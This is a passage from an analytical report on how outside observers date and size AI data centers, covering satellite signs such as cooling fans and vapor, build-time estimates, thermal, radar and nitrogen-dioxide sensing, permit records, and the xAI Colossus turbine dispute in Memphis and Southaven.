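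Turning fans don't prove that the chips are working, because engineers also run the cooling during tests. At Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, the interpretation depended on how many fans were turning and what was around the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, land clearing began in October 2023. An image from September 8, 2025 shows color on a few fans, with construction equipment and unfinished land around the two buildings. Epoch AI took this to be testing and estimated that the buildings would start operating 90 days later, on December 7. In the next sharp image, from early May 2026, many fans have color and cars are parked at the entrances, which Epoch AI calls strong evidence of operation.

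The conclusion about May is reasonable, but it doesn't confirm the December date. Epoch AI's timeline counts 151,000 H100-equivalents for Meta from December 7, but Epoch AI lists only two sharp images of the site, nearly eight months apart. The buildings could have started up at almost any time between them.

Epoch AI does not always require so much evidence. Its *Google Bristow* treats a third building as operational based on colored fans alone, while *Google Arcola* also cites direct visual verification. *Meta Huntsville* does not accept color on a few fans as evidence of operation while construction continues. The number of active fans and the state of the ground around them are the best guides to whether a building is in use or still in testing.

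Visible water vapor is about as strong a sign that a building is running as a large number of colored fans. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats vapor as clear evidence that two buildings were running, though a short test of the cooling towers could also produce a plume. The absence of a plume means little, because plumes are hard to see on warm, dry days and many sites don't evaporate water. Eagle Mountain, for example, would never have a plume because it uses dry coolers, which pass heat to the air without evaporation.

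Parked cars are the weakest of these signs. The Federation of American Scientists notes that vehicles only show that staff are probably on site, and construction workers park there too. At Eagle Mountain, the cars support the evidence from the fans but would prove little on their own.

Snow on cooling equipment can indicate which units are running. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, an image from December 2025 shows snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two buildings. In site notes republished by Globaia (2026), Epoch AI concluded that those chillers were off and the others were on, because warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow.

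Drone video shows whether fans are turning, so analysts don't have to interpret colors. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* uses it to confirm the start-up of a second building. Analysts can also look for heat with thermal cameras on drones or satellites. Video can also contradict a company's schedule. At the Lake Mariner campus in New York State, the landlord TeraWulf had said that half of a building leased to Core42 was operational in February 2026 and that the other half would follow in March. A drone video from May 8 showed no fans moving. According to the notes in Globaia's copy, this suggests that the building was not in use, but the same notes list it as operational from March 31. The database can therefore list a building as operational when it is ready but shows no sign of use.

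### How long construction takes

Epoch AI measures build times by recording when clearing or construction began, when the site first operated, and when its facility power reached 1 GW. Epoch AI (2025) reported that some gigawatt-scale sites take two years or less to build. This was partly a forecast, because it did not expect the first sites to reach 1 GW until early 2026. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the full range in Epoch AI's data as just over a year to about 3.6 years.

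More recently, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Its notes on individual buildings include many that took longer:

| Site | Clearing or grading | Start | Months | Evidence for the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core42 Lake Mariner, Building 1 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | 12 | Company report |
| Meta Los Lunas | Jul 2024 | Mar 2026 | 19 | Looks operational |
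| Meta Sarpy | Aug 2024 | Aug 2026 | 24 | Projection |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | Oct 2023 | Dec 2025 | 26 | Projection |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, Building 1 | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | Company announcement |
| Meta Gallatin | Sep 2023 | Jun 2026 | 33 | Projection |
| Microsoft SAT40, Building 1 | Dec 2018 | May 2024 | 65 | Projection |

Size doesn't explain the differences well. The fastest building in the table is the smallest, at 16 MW, but SAT40's first building has only 47 MW and took more than five years. "Under two years" is a fair description of the fastest large projects but a poor default when nothing else is known about a site.

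Knowing which company is building a data center also doesn't reliably predict how long construction will take. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reviewed 138 projects due to open in 2025. According to its *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027*, Meta had the fastest project, with the first structures up eight weeks after land clearing began, but the average build time of Meta's 11 projects was longer than the industry average.

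### Projecting start dates

As the table shows, many start dates are projections. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the racks and network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI postpones the date until there is evidence of both.

For buildings that are nearly finished, Epoch AI estimates the remaining time from the work still visible. Its *Google New Albany* allows three more months for a building with all its cooling towers in place and light work around it. Epoch AI allowed four months for Meta's Gallatin building because construction equipment was still near the cooling system.

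The timeline of an earlier building on the same campus is usually the best basis for estimating how long a barely started one will take. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assumes that Building 4 will take 1 year and 8 months, as Building 3 did, and that Building 5 will follow about six months later. This approach accounts for the local workforce, the design and the owner's habits, but it fails if the owner changes the plan.

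Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a useful test because Microsoft announced when the first building started operating. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that the building's cooling and generators looked complete from above on September 26, 2025, with construction still visible around it. Microsoft announced that it was operational on April 16, 2026, more than six months later. Allowing three months from the September image would have given a date more than three months too early. In January 2026 the building looked complete, and Epoch AI refrained from calling it operational only because Microsoft's statements indicated that it was not fully so.

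Errors of this size also matter for claims about delays. According to Tom's Hardware, SynMax found that major projects would miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. A delay only slightly longer than that would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error in projecting the start date.

The rest of the Wisconsin site shows how a change of plan can make a forecast wrong. In January 2025 Microsoft paused early work on the second phase. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* reports that work stopped in two areas while the first phase continued. Microsoft said it was reviewing the scope of the project and recent changes in technology. It later resumed preliminary work on the 900-acre expansion area, then paused again, this time without giving a reason, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again*.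 Images can show that the ground is idle, but they could not have explained the first pause, and an analyst with only occasional sharp images might have missed the brief restart.

Global Construction Review's *Microsoft green lights second phase of “world’s most powerful AI” data centre* reports that Microsoft eventually confirmed the second phase and added $4 billion to the budget. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase to start in March 2026 and the whole site to be running by September 2027, but the first phase was about a month late. By May 2026, Microsoft had replaced the earthworks for its original design with new ones for nine more buildings, which Epoch AI now expects to start in May 2028.

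That date assumes two years of construction from the new earthworks. If the nine buildings take 33 months, as the first one did, they will not start up until February 2029.

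## Heat, radar and exhaust measured from above

A finished data center looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether its chips are busy or switched off, apart from clues such as colored fans and vapor. Thermal sensors and gas-measuring instruments record heat and exhaust, which change when the machines start. Radar records shape, as a photograph does, but works at night and through cloud.

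| Sensor | What it records | Pixel size | Published use at data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | Surface heat | 100 m | One exploratory image in Atlanta |
| MODIS | Surface heat | 500 m | Thousands of sites, with disputed results |
| HotSat-1 and HotSat-2 | Surface heat | 3.5 m | Seller's image of a bitcoin mine |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar echoes | 10 m | Proposed only |
| TEMPO | Nitrogen dioxide | about 2 × 4.5 km | Two studies of Colossus 2's turbines |
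| TROPOMI | Nitrogen dioxide | 3.6 × 5.6 km | One study of Colossus 2's turbines |

Of these, only the nitrogen dioxide instruments have given independent evidence of activity at a particular AI data center.

### Thermal images and pixel size

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and hotter surfaces give off more. A thermal sensor measures this radiation, and software converts it into land surface temperature, the temperature of the ground, roofs and treetops, not of the air above them. Sentinel-2 can't measure this temperature because its camera records only visible and near-infrared light, as Piksel's *Surface Temperature Satellite Data* explains. The usual free source is the American Landsat program, which has a thermal resolution of 100 m and images a place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026).

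Suppose a bank of cooling equipment measures 10 m by 10 m and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. It covers 100 m² of a Landsat pixel's 10,000 m², or 1%, so it raises the pixel's average by only about 0.1 °C, which a patch of dry grass could also do. A 3.5 m pixel covers about 12 m². The equipment has the area of about eight of these pixels, and usually four pixels lie entirely inside it and record the full 10 °C difference.

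The 10 °C figure is realistic. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled condensers discharge air 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. However, a satellite would mostly record the temperature of the equipment itself.

Landsat can show a whole data hall as a warm patch. In a 2025 poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, Friedland and Holloway used images from the first half of 2022 to show that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings, which they took as a sign of excess heat from the facility. But sunlight also warms roofs, and they had not yet compared the building's temperature with that of a warehouse or with its own earlier temperatures.

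Night images would reduce this problem, because the sun stops heating the roof while the chips keep running. Landsat normally passes in the morning, so it also misses the hottest part of the day, according to NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026).

### SatVu's images

SatVu, a London company, sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 m. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said the heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed clearly which parts of the site were active or dormant. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in the town, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

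SatVu described the image as showing "near-real-time activity". However, Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, so it was at least about two years old. The release also includes no operating records that an outsider could use to check the labels "active" and "dormant".

SatVu told investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) that heat often reveals that a data centre has started up days or weeks before the public announcement, and promised round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather". But clouds block thermal infrared, and SatVu had no working satellite at the time.

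SpaceX launched the replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. Its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, but no data center. The satellite photographed the Cuban site, a refinery, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu hopes to sell similar advance notice about data centers. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record, HotSat-2 crosses the equator northbound at noon local time, so its southbound pass is around midnight, which is better for observing data centers.

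SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) describes how AllSource Analysis, a separate company, examined HotSat-2 images of a gas export terminal in Texas. On May 3, 2026, AllSource saw no heat from the terminal's first production line. On July 9, it saw heat at the gas turbines' exhaust stacks and along rows of fan-cooled heat exchangers, and concluded that the line was running. This is encouraging for monitoring data centers, because the exchangers do much the same job as a data center's dry coolers. But AllSource is SatVu's partner, also used other data, and knew the plant's layout.

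No one appears to have published an independent test of SatVu's images at a data center. Such a test would be simple to design. Analysts who did not know when a site opened could examine images from before and after the opening, then check their conclusions against the operator's power records.

### The "data heat island" dispute

The largest study of surface heat around data centers used much coarser images. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, combined MODIS temperatures for 2004–2024, on a 500 m grid, with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. They kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to limit the influence of other human activity. For each site they compared the surface temperature in the month it started operating, T₀, with the average of the previous k months:

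ΔT = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) / k

With k = 60 months (five years), the average rise was 2.07 °C, with individual sites ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Marinoni and colleagues also reported a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect up to 10 km. They estimated that 343 million people could be affected.

The study compares each site only with its own past, with no control group of new warehouses and no correction for fields that builders replaced with roofs and parking lots. In forested regions, vegetation keeps rural surfaces 10–20 °C cooler than urban ones, according to NASA, so construction alone can produce a large temperature rise. If waste heat did cause the temperature rise in the study, free satellite data could reveal when a data center starts up.

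In a detailed criticism, the blogger Masley calculated the effect of roofs and paving on a 500 m pixel, which covers 250,000 m². If they are 20 °C warmer than grass, 25,000 m² of them, an ordinary size for a data center and its parking lot, would raise the pixel's average temperature by 2 °C.

Masley then estimated that a 100 MW data center would supply 12.5 watts per square meter to a circle of 1.6 km radius if all its waste heat reached the ground. Keeping that surface warmer by the 1.5 °C the study reports would take at least 15 watts per square meter. Most of the heat rises and blows away, so Masley put the realistic warming at 0.02–0.05 °C, or 1–3% of the reported rise. Judge (2026), writing for the industry body Uptime Institute in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, adds that most of the sites are only about 10–20 MW and predate the AI boom.

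Paving is a convincing explanation for the warming close to the buildings, but it doesn't explain the timing. The temperature jumps in the month a data center opens, whereas builders lay roofs and paving earlier, and Masley admits to having no good explanation for this. Waste heat should not produce a sudden jump either, because operators fill data centers gradually.

The distant warming is just as puzzling. To raise the average by 1 °C across a circle of 4.5 km radius, builders would have to cover about 3 km² of grass with roofs and paving. For waste heat to have the same effect, it would have to deliver more than 600 MW to the ground, but most of the sites use only 10–20 MW. Part of the result may therefore be an artifact of the data or its processing. Until someone finds the cause, a jump in MODIS temperature is not good evidence that a data center has started operating.

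Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University separated waste heat more successfully, but from the ground. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with temperature sensors simultaneously upwind and downwind of four data centers near Phoenix, with capacities from 36 to 169 MW. The downwind air was on average 0.7–0.9 °C warmer than the upwind air, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. They could detect the effect up to about 500 m from the site, the width of a single MODIS pixel. Some of the warmth may have come from hot roofs and paving, since the wind crosses them too.

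### Radar through cloud and darkness

A radar satellite sends microwave pulses toward the ground and records the echoes. It needs no sunlight, and the pulses pass through cloud. To get a sharp image from a small antenna, the satellite combines the echoes it collects while flying past the target. The Alaska Satellite Facility says this imitates an antenna miles longer than any real one, which is why the technique is called synthetic aperture radar.

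Smooth ground reflects most of each radar pulse away from the satellite and looks dark, while walls and metal frames send back strong echoes. Even a small building or antenna can stand out, according to *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information* (2025). Radar could therefore help analysts date steel framing, which Sentinel-2's optical images are too coarse to show. Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites are no sharper, at about 10 m, but a frame's strong echo might reveal it. Radar also works through cloud, so in a cloudy season it could narrow the range of possible dates for a new building.

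No published study appears to test these uses on data centers, so they remain proposals. The closest examples come from other industries. *Global Offshore Wind Infrastructure* (2026) uses long series of Sentinel-1 images to follow the installation of wind turbines at sea, where a metal tower stands out against dark water. A data hall surrounded by cranes and other buildings would be harder to isolate. The Space Review's *Seeing through the storm* compares optical and radar images of Intel's Ohio One chip factory during construction. Clouds hide part of the optical image, while the radar image shows the structures. The comparison doesn't test how accurately radar can date the work.

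Analysts also have to compare images taken on passes in the same direction. Tall objects appear to lean toward the satellite, so they shift one way on northbound passes and the other way on southbound ones. Software that compares images from opposite directions performs very poorly.

Sharper radar images are available commercially. Janes reports that the rocket that launched HotSat-2 also carried six radar satellites with a resolution of 25 cm. Such images could show much more of a building's structure, but an ordinary radar image can't show whether the computers inside are on.

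### Exhaust from gas turbines

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOₓ), a mixture of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs particular colors of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can estimate how much is in the column of air below. TROPOMI, on a European satellite, covers the whole world daily, according to *CityAQVis* (2025). NASA's TEMPO stays above North America and measures hourly during daylight. One pixel of either instrument can contain a whole campus and the surrounding neighborhood, so analysts combine many images with wind data to separate a power plant from city traffic.

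Two research groups have done this for Colossus 2. Its turbines stand about 1.5 km from the data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By August 2026 the site had 69 trailer-mounted turbines with a total capacity of about 1.8 GW. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most of the NOₓ.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) rotated the cloud-free TEMPO images from each two-week period so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Averaging the rotated images made the plume stand out from the noise. The paper then subtracted the pattern seen before the turbines arrived. Multiplying the nitrogen dioxide across the plume by the wind speed gave an emission rate, which it increased by 38% to include nitric oxide.

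To check the method, Gauld and colleagues applied it to seven power plants with measuring instruments in their stacks. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers multiplied their Colossus 2 estimates by the same factor. For the months after February 2026, this raised the estimate from 489 to 870 ± 165 kg of NOₓ per hour. They first detected a plume in December 2025, about four months after the first turbines arrived.

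*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang et al., 2026) compared nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10–20 km away, using the same hours and dates in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From April to July 2026, the difference grew by an amount equal to 49% of the earlier level near the site. The increase followed the wind and grew as more turbines arrived. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. Construction was not the cause either, because the same method found no increase at a large data center campus under construction in Louisiana.

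TROPOMI data confirmed the result. Among 656 urban locations in the United States, Southaven had the most unusual increase. Qiang and colleagues also searched TEMPO data for the whole contiguous United States without assuming where the sources were. Southaven ranked first, or second to a Colorado wildfire, in every version of the search that produced a ranking. A national search by exhaust could therefore lead analysts to an unreported site if the site burned enough gas without SCR.

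The two groups agree that the turbines were running and that emissions rose, but they disagree on the amount. Qiang and colleagues put the average at 216 kg per hour from April to July, a quarter of Gauld and colleagues' figure for a similar period. Qiang's group calculated its figure from the turbines' models, known emission rates and operating hours, not from the satellite data. Gas deliveries from mid-July to September imply 181–309 kg per hour, which supports the lower estimate.

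The higher estimate is also hard to reconcile with the size of the fleet. Qiang and colleagues assume that turbines without SCR emit 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 870 kg per hour would require about 1,900 MW, more than the fleet's capacity. Either the turbines were much dirtier than tests of similar units suggest, or Gauld and colleagues' estimate is too high. Until the groups resolve this discrepancy, an analyst who estimates power from exhaust could be wrong by a factor of four.

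Pollution controls matter even more. With SCR, a turbine emits about 0.04 kg per megawatt-hour, so a gigawatt would produce only 40 kg per hour, less than the roughly 100 kg per hour that Qiang and colleagues estimate they could detect at Southaven. A large site with clean turbines could therefore go undetected, and a site on grid power has no turbine plume. Gauld and colleagues suggest using satellites such as TROPOMI for data centers outside North America, but so far this is only a proposal.

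Even a clear exhaust plume shows only that turbines are running, not what they power. Analysts knew from other records that the turbines in Southaven supply Colossus 2. Heat from a data hall's own cooling equipment is more direct evidence of computing, but a megawatt of computing gives off the same heat whether the chips are mining bitcoin, training a model or answering customers' questions.

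## Permits, land records and utility filings

Property records, a state permit and court filings link the Southaven turbines to xAI and Colossus 2. In the United States, a company that wants to build a large data center has to deal with a local government, a utility and usually an environmental regulator. The paperwork may give the site's address, its owner or its power in megawatts before there is anything to photograph.

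### What each record contains

| Record | Usual timing | What it may contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land sale or parcel record | Before construction | Boundaries, address, legal owner | Owner is often a shell company |
| Request for grid power | Before construction, with later revisions | Megawatts requested, new substations | Seldom public in full, and not a commitment |
| Zoning change, tax abatement agreement | Before construction | Site plan, promised investment, developer | Developer may build less or later |
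| Utility commission case | Before a utility builds plants or lines for the site | New plants and lines, sometimes the site's load | Customer's name and load may be confidential |
| Grid operator's load forecast | Years ahead | Expected growth in demand by area | Seldom names sites |
| Air permit | Before generators or turbines arrive | Number, model and size of the units | Omits exempt units |
| Building permit | Before work on each building | Floor area, plans | Little about the computers |
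| Water permit | Before heavy water use begins | Volume, a clue to the type of cooling | Dry-cooled sites use little water |

Air permits are usually the best of these records for estimating power. Epoch AI uses them to find the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Permits can also describe the cooling. For one building at Google's Omaha site, a permit document lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the building can reject about 212 MW of heat.

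Water records helped less at xAI's two Memphis sites. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), agreed to supply Colossus 1 with up to 1 million gallons a day, according to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*. By May 2025, xAI had not asked for extra water at Colossus 2. That fits the air-based cooling that later appeared in images, but at the time xAI might still have been planning to ask.

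Local governments sign tax abatement agreements to attract investment, and Epoch AI used one to research developer Crusoe's Goodnight site. An agreement can also be older than the data center. The building that houses Colossus 1 came with a 15-year, 75% property tax abatement originally granted for an Electrolux appliance factory.

Federal land records are another early source. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports that 17 of the 35 proposals are for campuses and 13 are for broader AI infrastructure.

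In most states, a private utility that wants to build a power plant for one large customer has to justify the cost to a state commission, and the public can read much of the case. Colossus went through a different process because its city-owned utility, MLGW, distributes power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation whose own board approves large new loads. Grid operators, which run the transmission network across several states, publish forecasts for wider areas. MISO, which covers much of the central United States, reported announcements of new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers.

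### From a shell company to a satellite image

Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains its search in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. It also tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects, but data centers have no public queue to download. Three people spent most of a summer building the first data center list.

Searchers went through hundreds of environmental permits. Virginia publishes a list of the air permits it has issued to data centers, but in Texas and California they had to find the data centers in general archives. The names in the records often did not identify the company involved. Meta has operated as Wildcat LLC, and the Texas database held 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center.

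After identifying a developer, the searchers read its website, where one project could lead them to 20 more. Investor presentations often gave the exact capacity and timing of each phase. Applied Digital, for example, published these details for its Polaris Forge 1 site in North Dakota. The searchers also looked for local news from the same city and county, because reporters who attend county meetings hear about zoning change requests.

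To put a project on the map, an analyst can look up the company's land in the county's parcel records and then order an image. The power plant for Colossus 2 shows how the pieces connect:

1. The company: Mississippi's air permit went to MZX Tech, as NAACP (2026) notes. The name gives no hint of xAI. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), MZX Tech is a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas, and xAI owns all of it.
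2. The parcel: MZX Tech owns 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven, the site of a former Duke Energy power plant.
3. The permit: in March 2026 the state allowed 41 permanent gas turbines there.
4. The image: in a satellite picture from May 13, 2026, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines, as Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports.

This search is much easier in hindsight, because the lawsuit publicized every link. In the summer of 2025, an analyst would have found a little-known company, an old power plant and no air permit. The hardest step is usually connecting the shell company to its parent. Analysts look for a shared mailing address, a familiar name among the people who signed the application, or a reporter who has already asked about the connection.

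Cleanview's 500 projects are plans, and some may never have a customer, because developers sometimes advertise a gigawatt site to attract a tenant. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, which is one reason its list is so much shorter. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists parcel records, air permits and federal registries behind the tracker computecompute.org, but the tracker's baseline is Epoch AI's data, so it is not fully independent of Epoch AI's list.

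### Adding up the generators in an air permit

An analyst can estimate the capacity of a power plant from its air permit by multiplying the number of units of each model by their rating. Cleanview gives these figures for the 41 turbines in the Southaven permit:

| Model | Units | Rating (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 | 280.5 |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 | 560 |
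| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| All | 41 | | 1,240.5 |

If every turbine ran at its full rating and the data center had a peak PUE of 1.4, the plant could support about 886 MW of IT power. The real figure would be lower, because operators hold some turbines back for maintenance and gas turbines produce less in hot weather.

The sum is correct, but as of mid-May 2026 xAI had not installed any of the 41 turbines it covers. The roughly 59 turbines in the image were temporary units without air permits, and Cleanview put their capacity at about 1.3 GW. The two capacity totals differ by only about 5%, so an analyst who compared them could easily have concluded that the image confirmed the permit. Comparing the number and models of the turbines would have exposed the mistake.

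Backup generator capacities can be added up the same way, but the total is a less reliable guide to the site's load. Suppose a permit lists 50 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 150 MW. If five are spares and the rest can carry the whole site, the peak load is 135 MW. The permit total overstates the load even more if it also covers buildings that don't exist yet. But if the operator backs up only half of the site, with no spares, the load is 300 MW, twice the permit total.

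Epoch AI finds that operators often install enough backup power to meet peak load, but that some install much less, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from its last saved state after a power cut, whereas a bank's computers have to stay on. Backup capacity is therefore not a reliable upper limit on load at a very large AI site.

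### The grid supply of Colossus

MLGW's public statements give an unusually clear account of how one AI site obtained its grid power. MLGW (2025) explained in a May 5 update that any customer who wants 5 MW or more must pay for a study of the effects on the network. MLGW and TVA then identify the necessary upgrades, and the TVA board makes the final decision for loads as large as xAI's.

xAI asked for 300 MW at Colossus 1, in two steps of 150 MW. By the time of the update, it was receiving the first 150 MW, 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one built at its expense. For the second step, the study was complete and another substation was under construction, but the TVA board had not decided. In January, MLGW's chief executive had still been unsure when or if that load would come online, according to Fortune (2025). In May, MLGW expected to supply it by December.

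These figures can be used to test whether a substation's capacity can be estimated from its physical size. In July 2024, MLGW labeled the existing substation as 8 MW and the first new one, then only planned, as 150 MW. In the October 2025 image, the Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation roughly as large as the 150 MW one and inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW, which matches xAI's second request.

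The match is encouraging, but it is a weak test. The same utility built both substations for the same customer, which had asked for two equal amounts of power, so similar designs were likely. The analyst also had access to MLGW's figures. A proper test would cover many substations and hide their ratings from the analyst until the estimates were complete.

The first new substation supplied 142 MW because TVA had approved 150 MW in total and 8 MW of that came from elsewhere, so the 142 MW figure doesn't show the substation's capacity. In 2024 MLGW also planned to raise the capacity of a nearby substation to 50 MW for $760,000, according to the Memphis television station WREG. If this was the substation that later supplied the 8 MW, its capacity was about six times what xAI received from it. A utility can also make an upgrade like this by replacing equipment, without enlarging the yard. Comparing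 the sizes of two substations is reasonable for a rough estimate when they serve the same site and the capacity of one is known, but without such a neighbor, an estimate from size could be badly wrong.

Based on its images, Cleanview believes that the last substation is complete and that Colossus 1 now has 300 MW of grid power. Cleanview adds 198 MW from 12 gas turbines, for a total of about 500 MW. That total is the maximum supply, and the site's actual load may be far lower. The Memphis Flyer describes the turbines as backup, and xAI has agreed to draw less from the grid when demand is high. At those times, the turbines would replace grid power instead of adding to it.

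### The turbine dispute in Memphis

xAI did not wait for the substations. According to Cleanview, mobile generators arrived in June 2024, and the first group of chips had power by September. The dispute that followed was about whether a gas turbine on a trailer needs an air permit before it runs.

xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and the county invited public comments in April 2025. On March 31, an aircraft commissioned to inspect the site had photographed it for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit group of lawyers. The pictures showed 35 turbines.

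In the spring, xAI had no permit for any of its 35 turbines. It was relying on an exemption for turbines that stay for no more than 364 days. MLGW still described the permit application as pending on May 5, and the county issued the permit on July 2, as the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported. This conflicts with the Federation of American Scientists' account, which says that xAI already had permits for 15 temporary turbines and that the other 20 clearly broke their terms. The photographs showed how many turbines there were, but whether xAI had broken the law depended on whether the exemption applied.

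The county said xAI met all relevant federal, state and local rules. xAI's permit was for 15 turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions. According to WREG, xAI said the controls would make its plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

The critics objected mainly to what had happened before the permit was granted. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) called the installation of the 35 turbines unlawful in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). State representative Justin J. Pearson said the permit would send the message that breaking environmental law was acceptable. SELC appealed the permit on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green. Wittenberg (2025) reported the appeal in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* two weeks after the county's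 decision.

The county's air pollution board heard the case for seven hours on December 15, 2025 and upheld the permit 6 to 1. SELC argued that the county should delay the permanent permit because the temporary turbines had run illegally. xAI's lawyer replied that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", and the county's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised that the turbines needed no permit. According to the Tri-State Defender, it helped xAI that the temporary turbines were gone by the hearing. SELC complained that the board had dismissed the appeal without considering the legal merits.

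In early 2026 the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. The ruling undercut the county's argument but came too late to affect the board's vote. SELC and its clients were still challenging the Memphis permit in March, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

### Across the state line

By then, the larger dispute was in Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines for Colossus 2 would need no air permit. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers and temporary because they would stay for less than 12 months. xAI began with 18 turbines. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* includes thermal drone footage of turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the EPA's ruling.

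The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. In its complaint, it cites a federal definition under which a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". It also estimates that 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant of this kind needs a federal construction permit if it could emit 250 tons a year. In May the NAACP asked the judge to shut the turbines down until they had permits. It said each weighed 200,000 pounds and was over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

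xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. For anyone tracking Colossus 2, this is better evidence of the power source than an image, because xAI had to make the statement to a court.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the Southaven lawsuit on xAI's side, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer also wanted the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

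On July 30 the state and xAI agreed on dates for retiring the temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) describes a schedule under which retirement would begin on August 18, with most of the turbines stopped by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. Thirteen could run past their original 12 months, three of them by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed the 41 permanent turbines. xAI said it was rapidly removing the mobile units as permanent power came online. SELC called the order "a stark reversal" of the company's promise to run them for one year, according to the Memphis Flyer.

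Judge Debra Brown has since ruled against the government and xAI on two points. On October 19 she allowed the Justice Department to join the case but not to end it. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. Lin (2026) also reports, in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, that the state still considers the temporary turbines compliant with its rules.

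On October 30 the judge refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt from air permits as mobile sources. The state had told xAI that they were exempt, but she did not consider the court bound by that view. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the NAACP is seeking pollution controls and up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not order any turbine shut down, and the state's retirement schedule remains in place.

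### Counting turbines without a permit

xAI kept adding turbines during the legal dispute. The state said xAI did not have to report additions, so no public file showed the current number. Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* describes how the NAACP's own count was out of date when the group went to court in May.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Basis |
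|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | First group, in Rozier's account |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP complaint |
| Early May 2026 | 33 | NAACP's request to stop the turbines |
| May 2026 | 46 | State regulator |
| May 13, 2026 | about 59 | Cleanview's satellite count |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 69 | State's retirement order |

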